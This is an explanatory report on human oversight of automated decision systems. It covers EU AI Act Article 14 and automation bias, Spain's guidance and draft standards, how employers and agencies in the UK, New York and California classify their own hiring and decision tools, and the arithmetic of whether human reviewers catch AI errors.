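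Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only automation bias, although an overseer may also distrust a system too much or look for evidence that confirms a first impression. The psychological research they review traces automation bias to many causes, including tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, accountability for the result and how the screen presents information. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, and the deployer controls most of the other factors, but Article 14 places the duty to enable awareness of the bias on the provider alone.

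Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will treat the duty on automation bias in Article 14 as a duty to give notice. A provider could state in the manual or a pop-up that people tend to trust machines, and the overseer would go on trusting this one. They argue that the article should instead require measures that make automation bias less likely. The wording supports the narrower reading, because the European Parliament, in an opinion they quote, wrote of the need to "overcome" automation bias, while the article uses the much weaker "remain aware". But paragraph 4 implements the earlier paragraphs, which require effective oversight that reduces risk, and a pop-up that changes nobody's behaviour doesn't reduce risk. Their reading seems to fit the article as a whole better, though a provider could defend the narrower one in good faith.

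Explanations of the Act can easily overstate what it requires. VDE, for example, lists "prevention of automation bias" among the things oversight must ensure, but the Act does not demand that result. Engineers who followed VDE's summary would probably build something better than the article strictly requires, but they would misunderstand their legal duty.

Efforts to counter automation bias can also lead overseers to reject correct outputs. A provider might fill the screen with warnings to avoid being accused of encouraging blind trust. If a tool is right in 95 of 100 cases and nervous overseers reject 20 of its outputs, at least 15 of those rejections are mistakes, and the deployer and the people concerned bear the consequences. Enforcement would also be difficult, because one wrong approval does not prove bias, and for many decisions nobody can establish what the unbiased answer would have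 been.

The EDPS's *TechDispatch* (2025), from the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, warns more broadly that many common assumptions about how people monitor automated decisions are overly optimistic. It adds that organisations that accept these assumptions uncritically can end up with oversight that fails. Experiments on reviewers largely support this, so the choice of oversight measures matters more than how a notice is worded.

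### Spain's guide and the insulin pump

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, has gone further than most authorities in suggesting such measures. Its guide to Article 14, dated 10 December 2025, came out of a pilot in which companies worked through the Act's requirements with officials and advisers. The guide is not binding, and AESIA plans to revise it as the European standards develop.

One of the guide's two running examples is an invented "smart" insulin pump for people with a chronic disease, which reads the patient's blood values and proposes a dose. AESIA asks what would happen if a faulty sensor made the pump propose the wrong dose and no doctor checked it. The table uses the pump to show how the article connects to the measures in the guide.

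| Requirement in Article 14 | Measure for the pump |
|---|---|
| Effective oversight in use (paragraph 1) | An interface gives doctors, technicians and patients information in language each group understands |
| Prevent or minimise risks (paragraph 2) | Staff assess risks regularly, monitor blood values and handle alerts from the system or the patient |
| Understand the system and interpret its output (4a and 4c) | Doctors see enough medical detail to judge whether the doses have the right effect |
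| Remain aware of automation bias (4b) | Doctors receive training and face deliberately wrong doses in tests |
| Disregard, override or reverse (4d) | A doctor validates or adjusts each dose before the patient receives it |
| Stop the system (4e) | Someone can switch the system off immediately, and a continuity plan covers what happens next |

AESIA calls the tests a "forced error mode". The provider builds a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. For the pump, the system shows the doctor an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice it, mark it as wrong and enter the right one. The deployer runs these tests before the system goes live and can repeat them as training. AESIA confines the mode to test environments because a deliberately wrong output might cause a real error in live use.

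The forced error mode lets an employer observe whether overseers are alert to automation bias. A doctor who accepts eight of ten planted errors is not overseeing the system well, even if she has read about the bias. Confining planted errors to test environments is sensible when the output is a dose of insulin, but it weakens the evidence, because people who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual. AESIA also sets no pass mark. Its list of supporting documents includes manuals that describe the forced error mode, but no record of how many errors the doctors caught. A company could therefore have every document on the list even if its overseers miss most errors.

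Another of AESIA's measures produces a more useful record by having the system log both the dose it proposed and the dose the doctor finally chose. Someone could use that log to calculate how often doctors override the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that a checklist drawn from Article 14 can always be extended, so adding more items to the documentation would not solve the problem.

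AESIA disagrees with Baum and Laux about what kind of human role high-risk systems need. It usually recommends a human in the loop, who validates every action, even when there are many. It uses "human on the loop" more narrowly than Baum and Laux do, to mean someone who can only reverse actions afterwards. It does not particularly recommend that arrangement for high-risk uses because the harm may be hard to undo.

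AESIA's preference goes too far as a reading of the law. If Article 14 already required a person to approve every output, the special rule for biometric identification in paragraph 5 would add only a second reviewer, and its drafters would have had no reason to forbid action on an unconfirmed match. The preference can still be right as advice for a particular system. In AESIA's other example, a family waiting for a decision on social aid loses little if an official takes a day to read the file, and data protection law may require that involvement anyway.

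Overseeing the pump is harder than AESIA's guide suggests. In the guide, the patient waits for the doctor's approval before taking the dose. If a pump proposed an adjustment every five minutes, one patient would generate 288 requests a day, and a doctor with 50 such patients would have 14,400 to review. She could not examine them, and a delay overnight could harm the patient. For such a pump, dose limits, alarms and a safe fallback would probably protect the patient better than a doctor's approval.

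Manufacturers of such devices, including pumps, cannot yet know whether Article 14 will apply to their products in full. Under a provision added in July 2026, the Commission can limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to AI in certain regulated products where the sector's own law gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

### The draft technical standard

The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was originally going to cover logging and transparency as well, and VDE still described it that way in February 2026. The committee then gave oversight its own part. DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026, and public comments were open until 7 October.

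DIN sells the full draft from €105.20 but provides the table of contents for free. It lists clauses headed "Reaction timeframe" and "Overload and conflict". Both subjects concern an overseer's working conditions, which the definitions of meaningful involvement in data protection law mostly leave out. The headings don't show whether the draft sets a maximum reaction time or leaves each provider to work one out.

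The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. In a hiring system, these might mean a monthly check of rejected applications, a warning when the rejection rate jumps, and a recruiter who watches the ranking as it forms. These categories are broader than AESIA's preferred approach of approving every action, and they fit Baum and Laux's idea of a switch. An overseer who reviews last month's rejections can correct the system for later applicants but cannot prevent the rejections already sent.

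The draft has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. The committee has at least taken up the distinction that concerned Laux and Ruschemeier, who wanted the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. Providers who want the presumption of conformity will have to do more than print a warning if the testing clause turns out to be a firm requirement, but they could skip the testing if it is only a recommendation.

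The clauses on biometric identification cover technical means of preventing unreviewed matches, the independence of reviewers, and their competence. To keep reviewers independent, software could, for instance, hide the first reviewer's answer from the second until both have decided. Another clause, headed "Limitations on residual risk", appears under the measures that providers leave to deployers. It may limit how much risk a provider can pass on to deployers by telling them to be careful.

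The companion draft on logging illustrates how the committee turns a general term into tasks. DIN and the other national standards bodies received it for comment in May 2026. The provider has to determine an "appropriate" level of traceability by answering questions about each hazardous situation, such as whether the harm would be irreversible. If so, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. The provider still has to use judgement, but the questions are narrower than "what is appropriate?", and an outsider can check the answers.

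ISO/IEC 42105, an international document on human oversight of AI systems, is also in preparation. Genorma's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* describes it as guidance for organisations of every type on controlling and monitoring AI systems throughout their life. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists a draft that was open for comment until 16 February 2026. Companies outside Europe may find the document useful, but it cannot support the presumption of conformity because it is only guidance.

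### Who writes the standards

Working Group 4 of JTC 21, which deals with "foundational and societal aspects", is responsible for the oversight standard. JTC 21 is a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries, including several non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. The Danish standards body runs JTC 21's secretariat.

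Critics say that industry dominates these committees. Drafting takes years of meetings, and a large software company can pay an engineer to attend them, while a tenants' association concerned about housing algorithms probably cannot. The companies also have an interest in requirements that their existing products already meet.

The formal rules do limit what companies can do. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* explains that countries vote on the drafts and that 17 partner or liaison organisations can comment on them. The European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) notes that during a public enquiry, anyone in a member country with a stake in the matter can comment, even without belonging to the national standards body. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reports that the Commission received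 the draft on risk management before the public enquiry began.

None of this gives everyone equal influence. A country's vote reflects the views of the experts who took part in its national committee, and many of them may work for companies. By the time of the public enquiry, the text has a structure and vocabulary that a newcomer can hardly change in two months, and in this case those months fell in a quieter part of the year. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British page for comments on the oversight draft, shows four comments in total. More may have arrived by email or through national committees, but four is a small number for a document that could govern the oversight of hiring, credit and welfare systems across Europe.

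The criticism is fair about access to the drafting, but companies cannot pass a standard on their own. Excluding them would not help either, because the drafters need people who know how an alarm or an override function works in practice. Caseworkers, nurses and others who oversee such systems for a living would bring equally relevant knowledge, such as how staff respond to an alarm that rings forty times a shift. A public list of members by employer, with a record of whose comments changed the text, would let outsiders judge whether the drafting is balanced.

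### When the system is faster than the overseer

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps without waiting for instructions, which makes paragraph 4 harder to satisfy. Suppose an employer gives an agent its entire first selection round, including the rejection letters. The agent sends ten letters a second, and the overseer needs thirty seconds to notice a fault and press stop. By then, 300 people have received a letter. The number of wrong actions before a stop takes effect is roughly the agent's speed multiplied by the human's reaction time, and better training can shorten only the reaction time.

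Baum and Laux therefore describe "anticipatory" oversight, in which someone sets constraints and limits of authority before the agent acts. If the employer allows the agent at most twenty rejections an hour, a recruiter who checks every hour will find no more than twenty new mistaken rejections, however fast the agent works. Their own example is a car with automatic emergency braking. The driver cannot intervene in the half second before a collision, but may be able to adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand, perhaps within legal limits.

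Any design decision restricts what a system will later do. Baum and Laux give three conditions that distinguish oversight from ordinary engineering: the person sets the limits during the system's service life, sets them for a particular deployment, and can revise them after seeing how the system behaves. The last condition is the most important. An employer who chose the limit of twenty and has not looked at the results in the two years since has made a design decision but is not overseeing the system.

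The Act gives this idea some support. Paragraph 3 allows oversight measures that the provider builds into the system, and links such measures to the system's level of autonomy. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions operational constraints that the system cannot override (as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). The draft standard has a clause on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, so its drafters evidently expect such cases.

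Paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 14, however, require effective oversight while the system is in use, by people who can monitor, override and stop it. Baum and Laux's definition of an overseer also includes monitoring and intervening, and they leave open whether a particular case of anticipatory control meets it. Most likely, limits set in advance can help satisfy Article 14 but cannot replace a person who watches for alerts, examines the logs and can halt the agent.

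Limits of this kind also share a problem Hart identified in legislation, which is that nobody can foresee every combination of facts. A recruiter who forbids the agent to reject anyone with five years' experience still has to decide whether part-time work counts, and the agent may encounter such a case before the recruiter has decided. Baum and Laux mention research on agents that learn an individual user's expectations, which could fill some of these gaps. Someone would still need to oversee the agent by checking that it had understood those expectations correctly.

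### Reviewed text: a clause that already applies

Article 50(4) of the Act, which depends on human review, has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires anyone who professionally uses AI to generate or manipulate text, and publishes that text to inform the public on matters of public interest, to disclose that it is artificial. The July amendments gave providers of older AI generators until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty under Article 50(2), but did not defer the other transparency duties, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS.

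A publisher does not have to label AI-generated text if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for the publication. If a local newspaper has AI draft a report on a council meeting, and an editor checks the figures against the minutes before publication, the paper can publish the report without a label. If the draft is published automatically and the editor reads it the next morning, the exception does not cover the hours before the editor's review.

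The exception to labelling in Article 50(4) makes sense only if readers can rely on someone's judgement in place of the label, and nobody can exercise that judgement without reading the text. A publisher might still conclude that a glance is enough, because the article does not qualify "review" with "meaningful" or "effective". The temptation to add a nominal human reviewer is the same as under Article 22 of the GDPR.

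The requirement of editorial responsibility offers some protection against this, because outsiders can check it. A newspaper names its publisher, so a reader who finds a false figure knows whom to complain to or sue. It is much harder for outsiders to check whether anyone reviewed an article. If a website publishes 500 AI-written articles a day and has one editor on an eight-hour shift, she has just under a minute for each. The website may well have a responsible publisher, but it would have trouble showing that anybody had reviewed the articles.

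## How organisations classify their own systems, and what inspections found

An editor's website is the first to decide whether the single minute she spends counts as review, and quite possibly nobody else ever considers the question. Most laws on automated decisions rely on this kind of self-classification. Before an organisation audits a tool, explains it or offers people a way to object, it has to conclude that the law covers the tool, and it usually does so alone.

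Whether a rule covers a system often depends on how much a human contributes to the decision. The UK's safeguards apply only where nobody was meaningfully involved. New York City's hiring law covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a Connecticut law that from October 2027 will cover tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. Under any of these tests, an employer that names a recruiter as the decision-maker can argue that it owes applicants nothing further, even if it bought the software to reduce how much the recruiter has to read.

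In Illinois, by contrast, the duty to disclose AI use doesn't depend on how heavily anyone relies on the output, as Cunningham and Witt describe it. Since January 2026, employers there have had to tell employees when they use AI for hiring, promotion and similar purposes. The state has postponed its rules on what the notice must contain.

### What British employers told the regulator

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, draws on voluntary conversations with over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO believes "many" are probably taking solely automated decisions. It gives no count for either group, so the findings can't be turned into percentages.

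A typical tool gives each applicant a "fit" score based on a written application, a skills test or a recorded interview, with weights that the recruiter has chosen. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* chapter, employers generally required hiring managers to look at the scores on a dashboard and select people for the next stage by hand, and reasoned that a person therefore took every decision. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to open the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, so the software in effect decided whom to reject. Employers also could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying on the scores when there were many applications to review.

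In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can read every candidate's answers. She concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them, although her training told her to review all the scores. The ICO calls this rubber-stamping, meaning that she approves the output without examining it, and treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated. An employer that classified this system from the training manual would therefore have reached a different answer from one that observed how the manager used it.

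The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* gives a longer example, in which a hiring tool rejects everyone below a pass mark by automatic email and ranks the rest. Managers interview the highest scorers, then reject the other ranked applicants by hand without considering each application. The ICO counts both sets of rejections as automated, and only the choice made after a face-to-face interview as human. This matches the conclusion about the 1,950 unread applicants in the earlier hypothetical case. Because the same hiring round contains both automated and human decisions, an employer cannot sensibly classify the tool as a whole.

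According to the ICO's *Key findings* chapter, employers that did not realise they were automating decisions had not set up the safeguards the law requires for automated decisions, and they gave candidates information that was too vague. Many had ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision, though, which they could adapt fairly easily.

One company in the ICO's examples receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate places. It could pay people to read every application and describe its assessment tool as decision support, or it could save that money and accept that it is automating decisions. Problems arise when an employer wants both the saving and the lighter legal duties that apply to decision support.

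The ICO says this work was "not an audit or investigation". It names no employers or tools, and it studied processes without following up what happened to candidates, so it can't show that anyone lost a job they should have got. It set out to scrutinise major employers and recruitment platforms, and its findings may not apply to small firms, since one with forty applicants may well read every application. The findings may also understate non-compliance, because companies that volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably more confident of their compliance than those that decline. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking platform, in which 37% of 1,000 UK personnel and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely. That fits the ICO's findings, but Zinc has an interest in the market.

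The regulator also wrote to 16 organisations it believed were automating recruitment decisions. They have since committed to following its recommendations, according to National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*.

### How New York's rules narrowed the law

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion. Every year, they must commission an independent bias audit, which compares how the tool treats people by sex and race. They must also post a summary of the audit online and tell candidates about the tool. The law covers software derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI if it substantially assists or replaces discretionary decision-making.

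The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, then defined that phrase in its rules. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three situations the definition covers: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that other factors, including human judgement, supported.

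The test in the rules is whether a score outweighs each of the other criteria in a hiring decision, regardless of how much influence the score has. A score that makes up half of the decision substantially assists it in the ordinary sense of the words, but falls outside the law if an interview makes up the other half, because the score does not outweigh the interview. A score that counts for only a fifth falls inside the law if the employer divides the rest equally among eight other criteria, because each of those counts for a tenth.

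The weights also often exist only in the employer's description of its own process. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that two employers could use identical software and have different legal duties, so an audit might protect a job seeker at one employer but not the other.

But an employer can't rely on a fifty-fifty weighting if the score alone decides who gets an interview, because the law applies to screening people out as well as to the final choice. New York employers who overlook this make much the same mistake as the British ones.

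### Why a missing notice proves so little

Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers were complying. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search employers' websites and job-site profiles as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer, in October and November 2023. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 a notice to candidates. Only 267 of the employers were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, and they had posted 14 of the audit reports and 12 of the notices. Eleven employers had posted both.

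Wright and colleagues explain that this result cannot be read as 95% non-compliance. They list seven reasons why a search might find nothing, and the table shows each alongside the law's requirements.

| Why the search found nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but is unaware of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that its tool falls outside the law | Only if it is wrong |
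| It accepts that the law applies and is waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It sends candidates the notice by email or post | Not as regards the notice |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Perhaps, since the audit summary must be conspicuous |

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because the number using covered tools is unknown. Of the 267 employers with New York jobs, 14 had posted an audit. The compliance rate would be 100% if only those 14 used covered tools, but 7% if 200 employers did.

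The researchers also wrote to the employers, with help from the consumer organisation Consumer Reports. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied audits that the students had missed, which shows how hard the documents were to find. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply.

The sample is biased because Wright and colleagues drew it largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, mostly for professional jobs. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. Later evidence still points to few published audits. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit report they could find by early November 2024. They found 44, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

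### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Several could belong to one employer, and the Comptroller did not establish that each was a breach.

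The figures cannot measure how often employers wrongly classify themselves as exempt. Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had published bias audits, which is how Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had found them. (Timko and Schmidt's firm sells such audits, so it gains from stricter enforcement.) Every company had at least behaved as if the law might apply, so neither the city nor the Comptroller learned anything from the comparison about employers that had decided the law did not cover them.

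The department relied mostly on complaints to find the rest, and received very few. Part of the reason was poor call routing at the city's 311 helpline. When the Comptroller's staff phoned it with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer concerned. Better routing would solve only part of the problem. An employer that decides its tool is exempt sends no notice, so complaints are least likely to identify employers that have classified themselves as exempt.

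In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Under this law, one would expect no such evidence whether compliance was good or bad. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer complaint instructions, better tracking, more use of the city's technology office, and interviews and demonstrations of tools. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to develop ways of finding breaches without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. It said it depended on complaints because it lacked resources. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it.

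WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, along with a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. The department's added resources do not show that it has carried out its promises on Local Law 144. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt were still telling employers what could happen "if" the department implemented the recommendations.

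### California's agencies count to zero

Public bodies classify their own systems too. City & State (2026) reported that another state audit faulted New York City for relying on its agencies to self-report the AI tools they use. California has two years of published results from self-reporting.

A 2023 law requires California's Department of Technology to list every "high-risk automated decision system" in state agencies. The definition covers systems that "assist or replace" discretionary decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, for instance in criminal justice, education or employment. Unlike New York's definition, it does not require a system to "substantially" assist or replace those decisions, so an agency cannot remove a system from the inventory just because an official makes the final decision.

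In January 2025, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) listed no high-risk systems. The department had written to 204 agencies, and none of the 198 that replied (197, according to another passage in the report) had reported one. Those that replied included the prisons department and the unemployment benefits agency.

The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), released in June, lists six such systems in use, one in development and one abandoned trial. The first inventory was right to leave out the abandoned trial, a chatbot for reviewing job applications at a state university campus, because it dates from spring 2025. But KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reported that the others include systems the state had failed to disclose the year before.

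One of the six systems in use, the California Static Risk Assessment, fits any plausible reading of "assist or replace". It scores prisoners from 1 to 5 on the likelihood that they will be arrested for a serious crime within three years of release, and a score of 5 bars them from the state's community re-entry programmes. The prisons department cannot change an automated score, and a prisoner who disputes one must appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record.

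The unemployment agency's fraud software, a milder case, sorts claims by risk, and the agency says that staff review everything the software produces. Under the UK test, the decisions might count as human if staff really examine the claims. California's wording covers the software either way, and the agency now reports it.

The Department of Technology attributed the higher count to officials reviewing agencies' answers more closely and asking further questions, according to the HSJ Chronicle's *California Acknowledges Using High-Risk AI Tools*. This explains only part of the change. The follow-up interviews in the 2026 inventory were with agencies that had reported a high-risk system, so they were better suited to removing systems that didn't belong on the list than to finding ones that agencies had left off. Agencies could add systems after the deadline, and clearer instructions may have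 prompted some to do so, but an agency that answered "none" did not have to defend its answer in an interview.

Six agencies withdrew seven systems after reporting them. Two were traffic research tools at the transport department, and another was a camera system whose automated features were switched off. The Department of Technology agreed with every withdrawal, and most look right, since traffic research software doesn't make decisions about individual drivers. The Department of Rehabilitation's "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" is harder to judge from outside because the published explanation is only a few sentences long. The department says the system only compiles data, which the statute excludes.

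### Error, convenience or evasion

An organisation can misclassify a system because it misunderstands the law, because it prefers an arguable reading that saves it money, or because it knows the law applies and hopes nobody will notice. Guidance helps with misunderstandings, a tighter definition rules out the arguable reading, and deliberate evasion requires inspections and fines.

Some of the New York employers seem to have made an honest mistake. Wright and colleagues found statements telling job seekers that the company did not rely "solely" on automated tools, as if that exempted it from the law. But the law also applies when an employer gives a tool's output more weight than any other criterion. A company trying to deceive would be unlikely to publish reasoning that reveals the error, though these employers may have chosen the wrong test because they liked the result.

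The British employers' position, that a decision counts as human if a manager clicks a button, is probably closer to a convenient reading. It is wrong on the ICO's account of the law, but someone could believe it, and believing it let employers avoid a set of safeguards. The New York company that stopped using its tools for jobs in the city fits none of these groups, because it changed its practice rather than its interpretation of the definition.

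The best evidence of evasion is second-hand. Wright and colleagues cite interviews from a companion study in which several auditors described clients who had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. Those clients can't have misread the law's scope. They also had a motive, because the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while a published audit showing unequal results could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs far more. Wright and colleagues also found an employer that had taken down an unfavourable audit before their study began. The employer didn't answer their enquiry, and it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

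In most of the other cases, the evidence shows at best that the classification was wrong, not why. A website with no notice looks the same whichever explanation is true. The ICO got further because it could see how managers worked, but it did not examine what employers had believed or what their lawyers had advised. California's two inventories show that agencies left out systems they should have listed, and neither gives a reason.

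Dated records would help to distinguish the three. If an employer wrote down why it thought its tool was exempt before anyone challenged it, an inspector could see whether it had considered the right question. The employer's behaviour after a correction also helps. The 16 organisations that promised the ICO to improve may have been honestly mistaken or may just have been caught, and their promises are consistent with either. But if one of them carries on as before, it can no longer say that it misunderstood.

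### Were the definitions too unclear?

Employers reply that the definitions they were trying to apply were unclear, and their objection has some merit. New York's department needed two rounds of rule-making and postponed the law twice. The resulting definition depends on both the technical features of the software and how an employer weighs its criteria. There was no case law when Wright and colleagues did their research. In the UK, the new statutory wording took effect only after the ICO had finished talking to the employers.

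But the ICO's older guidance had already ruled out token involvement. Two careful lawyers might disagree about a manager who spends two minutes on each low-scoring application. A manager who glances at the candidates marked red and rejects them falls within what Hart calls the core of settled cases, as does a prison score that bars people from a programme.

If a definition is merely unclear, organisations should sometimes include systems that don't belong and sometimes leave out systems that do. California's agencies did both, which supports confusion as the explanation, at least for them. An agency that over-reports faces little more than an interview and an amended form. In New York, an employer that includes a doubtful tool has to buy an audit and publish figures that a plaintiff could use, and 23 of the 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues classified themselves as outside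 the law's scope. Some of them surely had no covered tool. Still, an unclear definition lets an employer with a doubtful tool choose its answer, and "not covered" is nearly always cheaper.

Much of what the ICO found did not depend on legal subtleties. To find out whether people or software are rejecting its candidates, an employer can begin by counting how many of the rejected applications anyone opened. Many recruitment systems could probably get this number from their logs. If lawmakers required every employer that claims an exemption to publish its reasons and this count, a missing notice would be much easier to interpret.

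## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

A log can show that a recruiter opened all 2,000 applications, but not whether she noticed the ones the software scored wrongly. If she corrects none of those errors, her review does not protect the applicants.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, begin with what oversight is for, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. They use "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms. In their account, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

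- she has the power to change what the system does, or what follows from it;
- she has access to the relevant facts, meaning that she knows enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it;
- she has self-control, so that she can decide on that action and carry it through;
- she has fitting intentions, which here means that she wants to reduce the risk.

How much power a human overseer needs depends on the system. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its recommendation and report the fault. Overseers have no power if the stop button is broken or their employer ignores their corrections. They also need self-control, which includes staying attentive. An ordinary person may not be able to do that while watching a fleet of self-driving cars that almost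 never go wrong.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a case in which human oversight failed for several reasons. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could formally override the result, but they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and the screen made it hard to judge whether the classification suited the person. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides, a problem that more training for advisers would not have solved.

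The four conditions help diagnose failures like this one, but they are less useful for judging in advance whether oversight will work. Sterz and colleagues consider an overseer's knowledge sufficient if she knows enough to achieve her objectives, and often the only way to tell is to see whether she does.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make results part of the definition of oversight, which they assess by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three increasingly difficult ways of reducing harm. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person corrects bad outputs and leaves good ones alone reliably enough that the person and the system together outperform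 either alone.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues until she has enough evidence to intervene. This can fail because a cue is unavailable, because she misses it or because she misreads it. For example, the housing clerk who has twelve seconds per name may see a one-line reason that leaves out an applicant's wheelchair use. She may also skip that detail when it is there, or read it without realising that the flat is on the third floor. The employer would have to change the screen in the first case, the workload in the second and perhaps the training in the third.

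### How a reviewer can add errors

Two measures describe how well someone reviews AI outputs. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs the reviewer overturns.

Suppose a bank's software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer catches 40% of the wrong ones, which removes 20 errors and leaves 30. She also overturns 3% of the 950 correct ones, which adds 28.5 errors on average. The bank ends up with about 59 errors, about nine more than it would have had without the review.

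| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Errors left | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| Catches 40%, wrongly overturns 3% | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 | 4.85% |
| Makes no mistakes | 50 | 0 | 0 | 5% |

A manager who looked only at override rates could hardly tell the reviewer in the second row from the perfect one. The rubber-stamping reviewer would look worst, although she leaves fewer errors than the second reviewer. To tell the reviewers apart, someone has to check which overrides were right.

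In general, if a system's error rate is p, and a reviewer overturns a share d of its wrong outputs and a share f of its correct ones, review removes d × p errors per case and adds f × (1 − p). Review helps only if it removes more errors than it adds. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. The reviewer in the example falls below that threshold, at about 13 times as likely.

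The same reviewer would be useful on a less accurate system. If the software got 200 of the 1,000 decisions wrong, she would catch 80 of those errors and wrongly overturn 24 correct decisions, reducing the total from 200 errors to 144. She breaks even when the software's error rate is about 7%. If a bank buys more accurate software and keeps its old review procedure, a reviewer who used to reduce the number of errors may therefore start to increase it.

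The arithmetic assumes a constant detection rate, but people tend to become less vigilant when errors are rare. It also counts every error equally. If each of the 20 errors she caught would have made a family lose its home, and each of the 28 she added delayed a credit card by a week, most people would want her to stay. Gaube and colleagues include severity in their definition for this reason.

### What experiments have found since Green's critique

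The best-known critique of oversight rules is *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, by the American researcher Ben Green, which first circulated in 2021. As Sterz and colleagues summarise it, Green examined 41 policy documents and found that they relied on human discretion and restricted fully automated decisions, although the evidence suggested that people may be poor at supervising such systems. Green wanted institutions to produce evidence that people could supervise these systems before requiring them to do so. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised a similar concern in 1983, when she pointed out the irony of automating a task because a machine does it better, then asking the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly.

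Researchers have since tested professionals on tasks much closer to these jobs. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe a large experiment that the EU's Joint Research Centre ran in 2023. The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They used the results to train models that predicted who would do well at the sums or repay the loan. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and a "fair" version left them out.

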